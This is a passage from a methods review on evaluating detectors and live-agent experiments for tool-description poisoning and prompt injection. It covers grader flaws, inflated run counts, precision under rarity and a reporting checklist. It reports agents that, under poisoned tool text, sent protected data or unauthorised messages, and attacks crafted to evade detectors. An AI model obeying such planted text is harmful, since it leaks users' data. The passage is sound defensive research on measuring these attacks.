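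To detect this error, Ahmed and Abbas propose a treatment-invariance test. Let B be the record of what the agent did, T the label for clean or poisoned text, and f the grader. For any two labels T₀ and T₁, a sound grader must satisfy:

f(B, T₀) = f(B, T₁)

To test a grader, a researcher changes only the label in the record of a run and grades the record again. If any result changes, the grader is using the label and the researcher should reject that grader. When Ahmed and Abbas switched off the flag, 31 recorded attack successes changed to a different result.

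A grader can pass this test and still be wrong because its definition of an attack is poor. The label can also leak into the record of behaviour before grading begins. Ahmed and Abbas built a program to check graders for such flaws, but it missed a planted example of this kind.

They then wrote a grader that used only the agent's actions and what the user had authorised. It sorted the 180 distinct requests in the experiment as follows:

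| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| The agent completed the task as authorised | 89 |
| The agent failed at the task but did nothing unauthorised | 3 |
| The agent sent an unauthorised message without protected data | 1 |
| The agent sent protected data to an unauthorised recipient | 3 |
| The run gave no valid result | 84 |

The old grader classified 70 requests as attack successes or attempts, but 58 of these were ordinary completed tasks. The three data leaks were real and happened only with poisoned text, but they all involved one model and two tasks, which is too little evidence to estimate an attack success rate.

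The 84 invalid results could also easily have been mistaken for failed attacks. One of the four models, Mistral-7B, gave no valid result for any of its 45 requests, so this mistake would have made it look perfectly secure even though the experiment produced no evidence about its security.

### From 10,200 runs to 180 requests

The original experiment had 10,200 runs, which sounds like a great deal of evidence. But the models ran with randomness switched off, so identical requests always produced identical answers. Ahmed and Abbas worked out how many different things they had really tested:

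- The runs had 150 task numbers but only 15 different tasks.
- Each task came with three versions of the tool text, which makes 45 different requests.
- Four models received each request, which makes 180 combinations of model and request.

The 10,200 runs covered only 180 distinct cases, each run about 57 times on average with the same result. Treating the repeats as independent would make the margin of error about 7.5 times too small (√(10,200 ÷ 180) ≈ 7.5). Even 180 overstates the variety, because the cases came from only 15 tasks.

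The audit also found that parts of the planned experiment had never taken place. The records listed attack texts from published benchmarks, but none of these texts had reached the models. They also listed several defences, but the prompts were identical under every defence label. A careless analysis could therefore have reported results for defences that were never applied.

The project had many of the usual safeguards, including frozen code, stored hashes and a full set of software tests. The tests had passed, but one test case contained the same mistaken assumption as the grader, so it accepted the error as correct.

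Two reviewers who did not know which text was poisoned examined the 96 valid results. They agreed with each other on all of them but disagreed with the corrected grader on four. In one of these, the agent had sent an unauthorised message, which the reviewers thought completed the attack but the grader counted only as an attempt.

### When attackers adapt

The attacks in a test set are fixed, but a real attacker can adapt to the detectors in use. Dai, Sun and Tao (2026), in *Spoofing the Toolbox*, found that tool definitions written to deceive agents got past most of the detectors they tested. Recall on published attacks is therefore best read as an upper limit on a detector's recall against someone trying to evade it.

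Lower recall also makes the rarity problem worse, because the number of false alarms stays the same. In the example with 10,000 tools, suppose new attacks cut MCP-Guard's recall in half. It would find about 50 poisoned tools and still flag 638 harmless ones, so its precision would fall from 13.5% to about 7%.

A more sensitive detector may not solve the problem. Dai and colleagues also tried PromptLocate, a general detector of prompt injection, and it flagged every harmless tool description. They explain that such detectors look for text that directs a model to do something, which tool descriptions naturally contain. PromptLocate could have had perfect recall on a test set with only poisoned definitions.

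### What a sound evaluation would report

A reader needs the numbers of correct and false alarms and of poisoned and harmless items. A marketplace can use those counts to calculate the precision for the share of poisoned tools it expects. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* also recommends comparing detectors only at false positive rates that a team could handle. Researchers should choose the threshold before they see the test results.

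The number of harmless items limits what a test can establish. If a detector raises no false alarms on n independent items, its true false positive rate is probably below 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. For a detector with a recall of 90%, this gives the following minimum sizes:

| Share of tools that are poisoned | False positive rate at which half the alarms are correct | Harmless items needed to establish it, with no false alarms |
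|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.91% | About 330 |
| 0.1% | 0.09% | About 3,300 |
| 0.01% | 0.009% | About 33,000 |

The 621 harmless items in the MCP-Guard test would be enough for the first row only. The random sample from the MCP registry had 2,766 tools on 195 servers, which is close to the size needed for the second row. But one server can offer as many as 300 tools, and tools from the same server are often similar, so the sample provides less information than 2,766 independent tools would. An evaluation should therefore report the number of servers as well as the number of tools.

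The harmless items should come from a random sample of the places where people will use the detector. Each source should ideally contain both poisoned and harmless tools, so that researchers can hold out one source at a time and report the results separately. It is also useful to report precision for each type of problem, since it ranged from 17% to 93% in Kraishan's census.

The report should explain who labelled the items, what they knew at the time, how often they agreed before discussion, and what the label means. A "correct" alarm might be one that a reader found plausible or one that an analyst reproduced in a sandbox. *Agent Smith in Action* makes this distinction by using separate levels for candidates, reports and confirmed findings. The versions and settings of the detector and any language model also matter, as seen with the three skill scanners.

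For experiments with live agents, Ahmed and Abbas propose a checklist with seven links:

1. The researchers state what should differ between the clean and the poisoned condition.
2. They keep the exact text that they sent to the model.
3. They confirm that this text reached the model's context.
4. They record the tool calls that really ran, not only those the model proposed.
5. They compare these calls with what the user had authorised.
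6. They grade the runs without access to the label and apply the treatment-invariance test.
7. They count distinct requests instead of repeated runs.

If any link fails, the researchers should not draw the conclusion that depends on it. They should keep invalid runs in the results as a separate category.

An evaluation should report recall separately for published attacks and for attacks by people who know how the detector works and have time to adapt to it. Researchers can describe the results for the adapted attacks without publishing the attack text.
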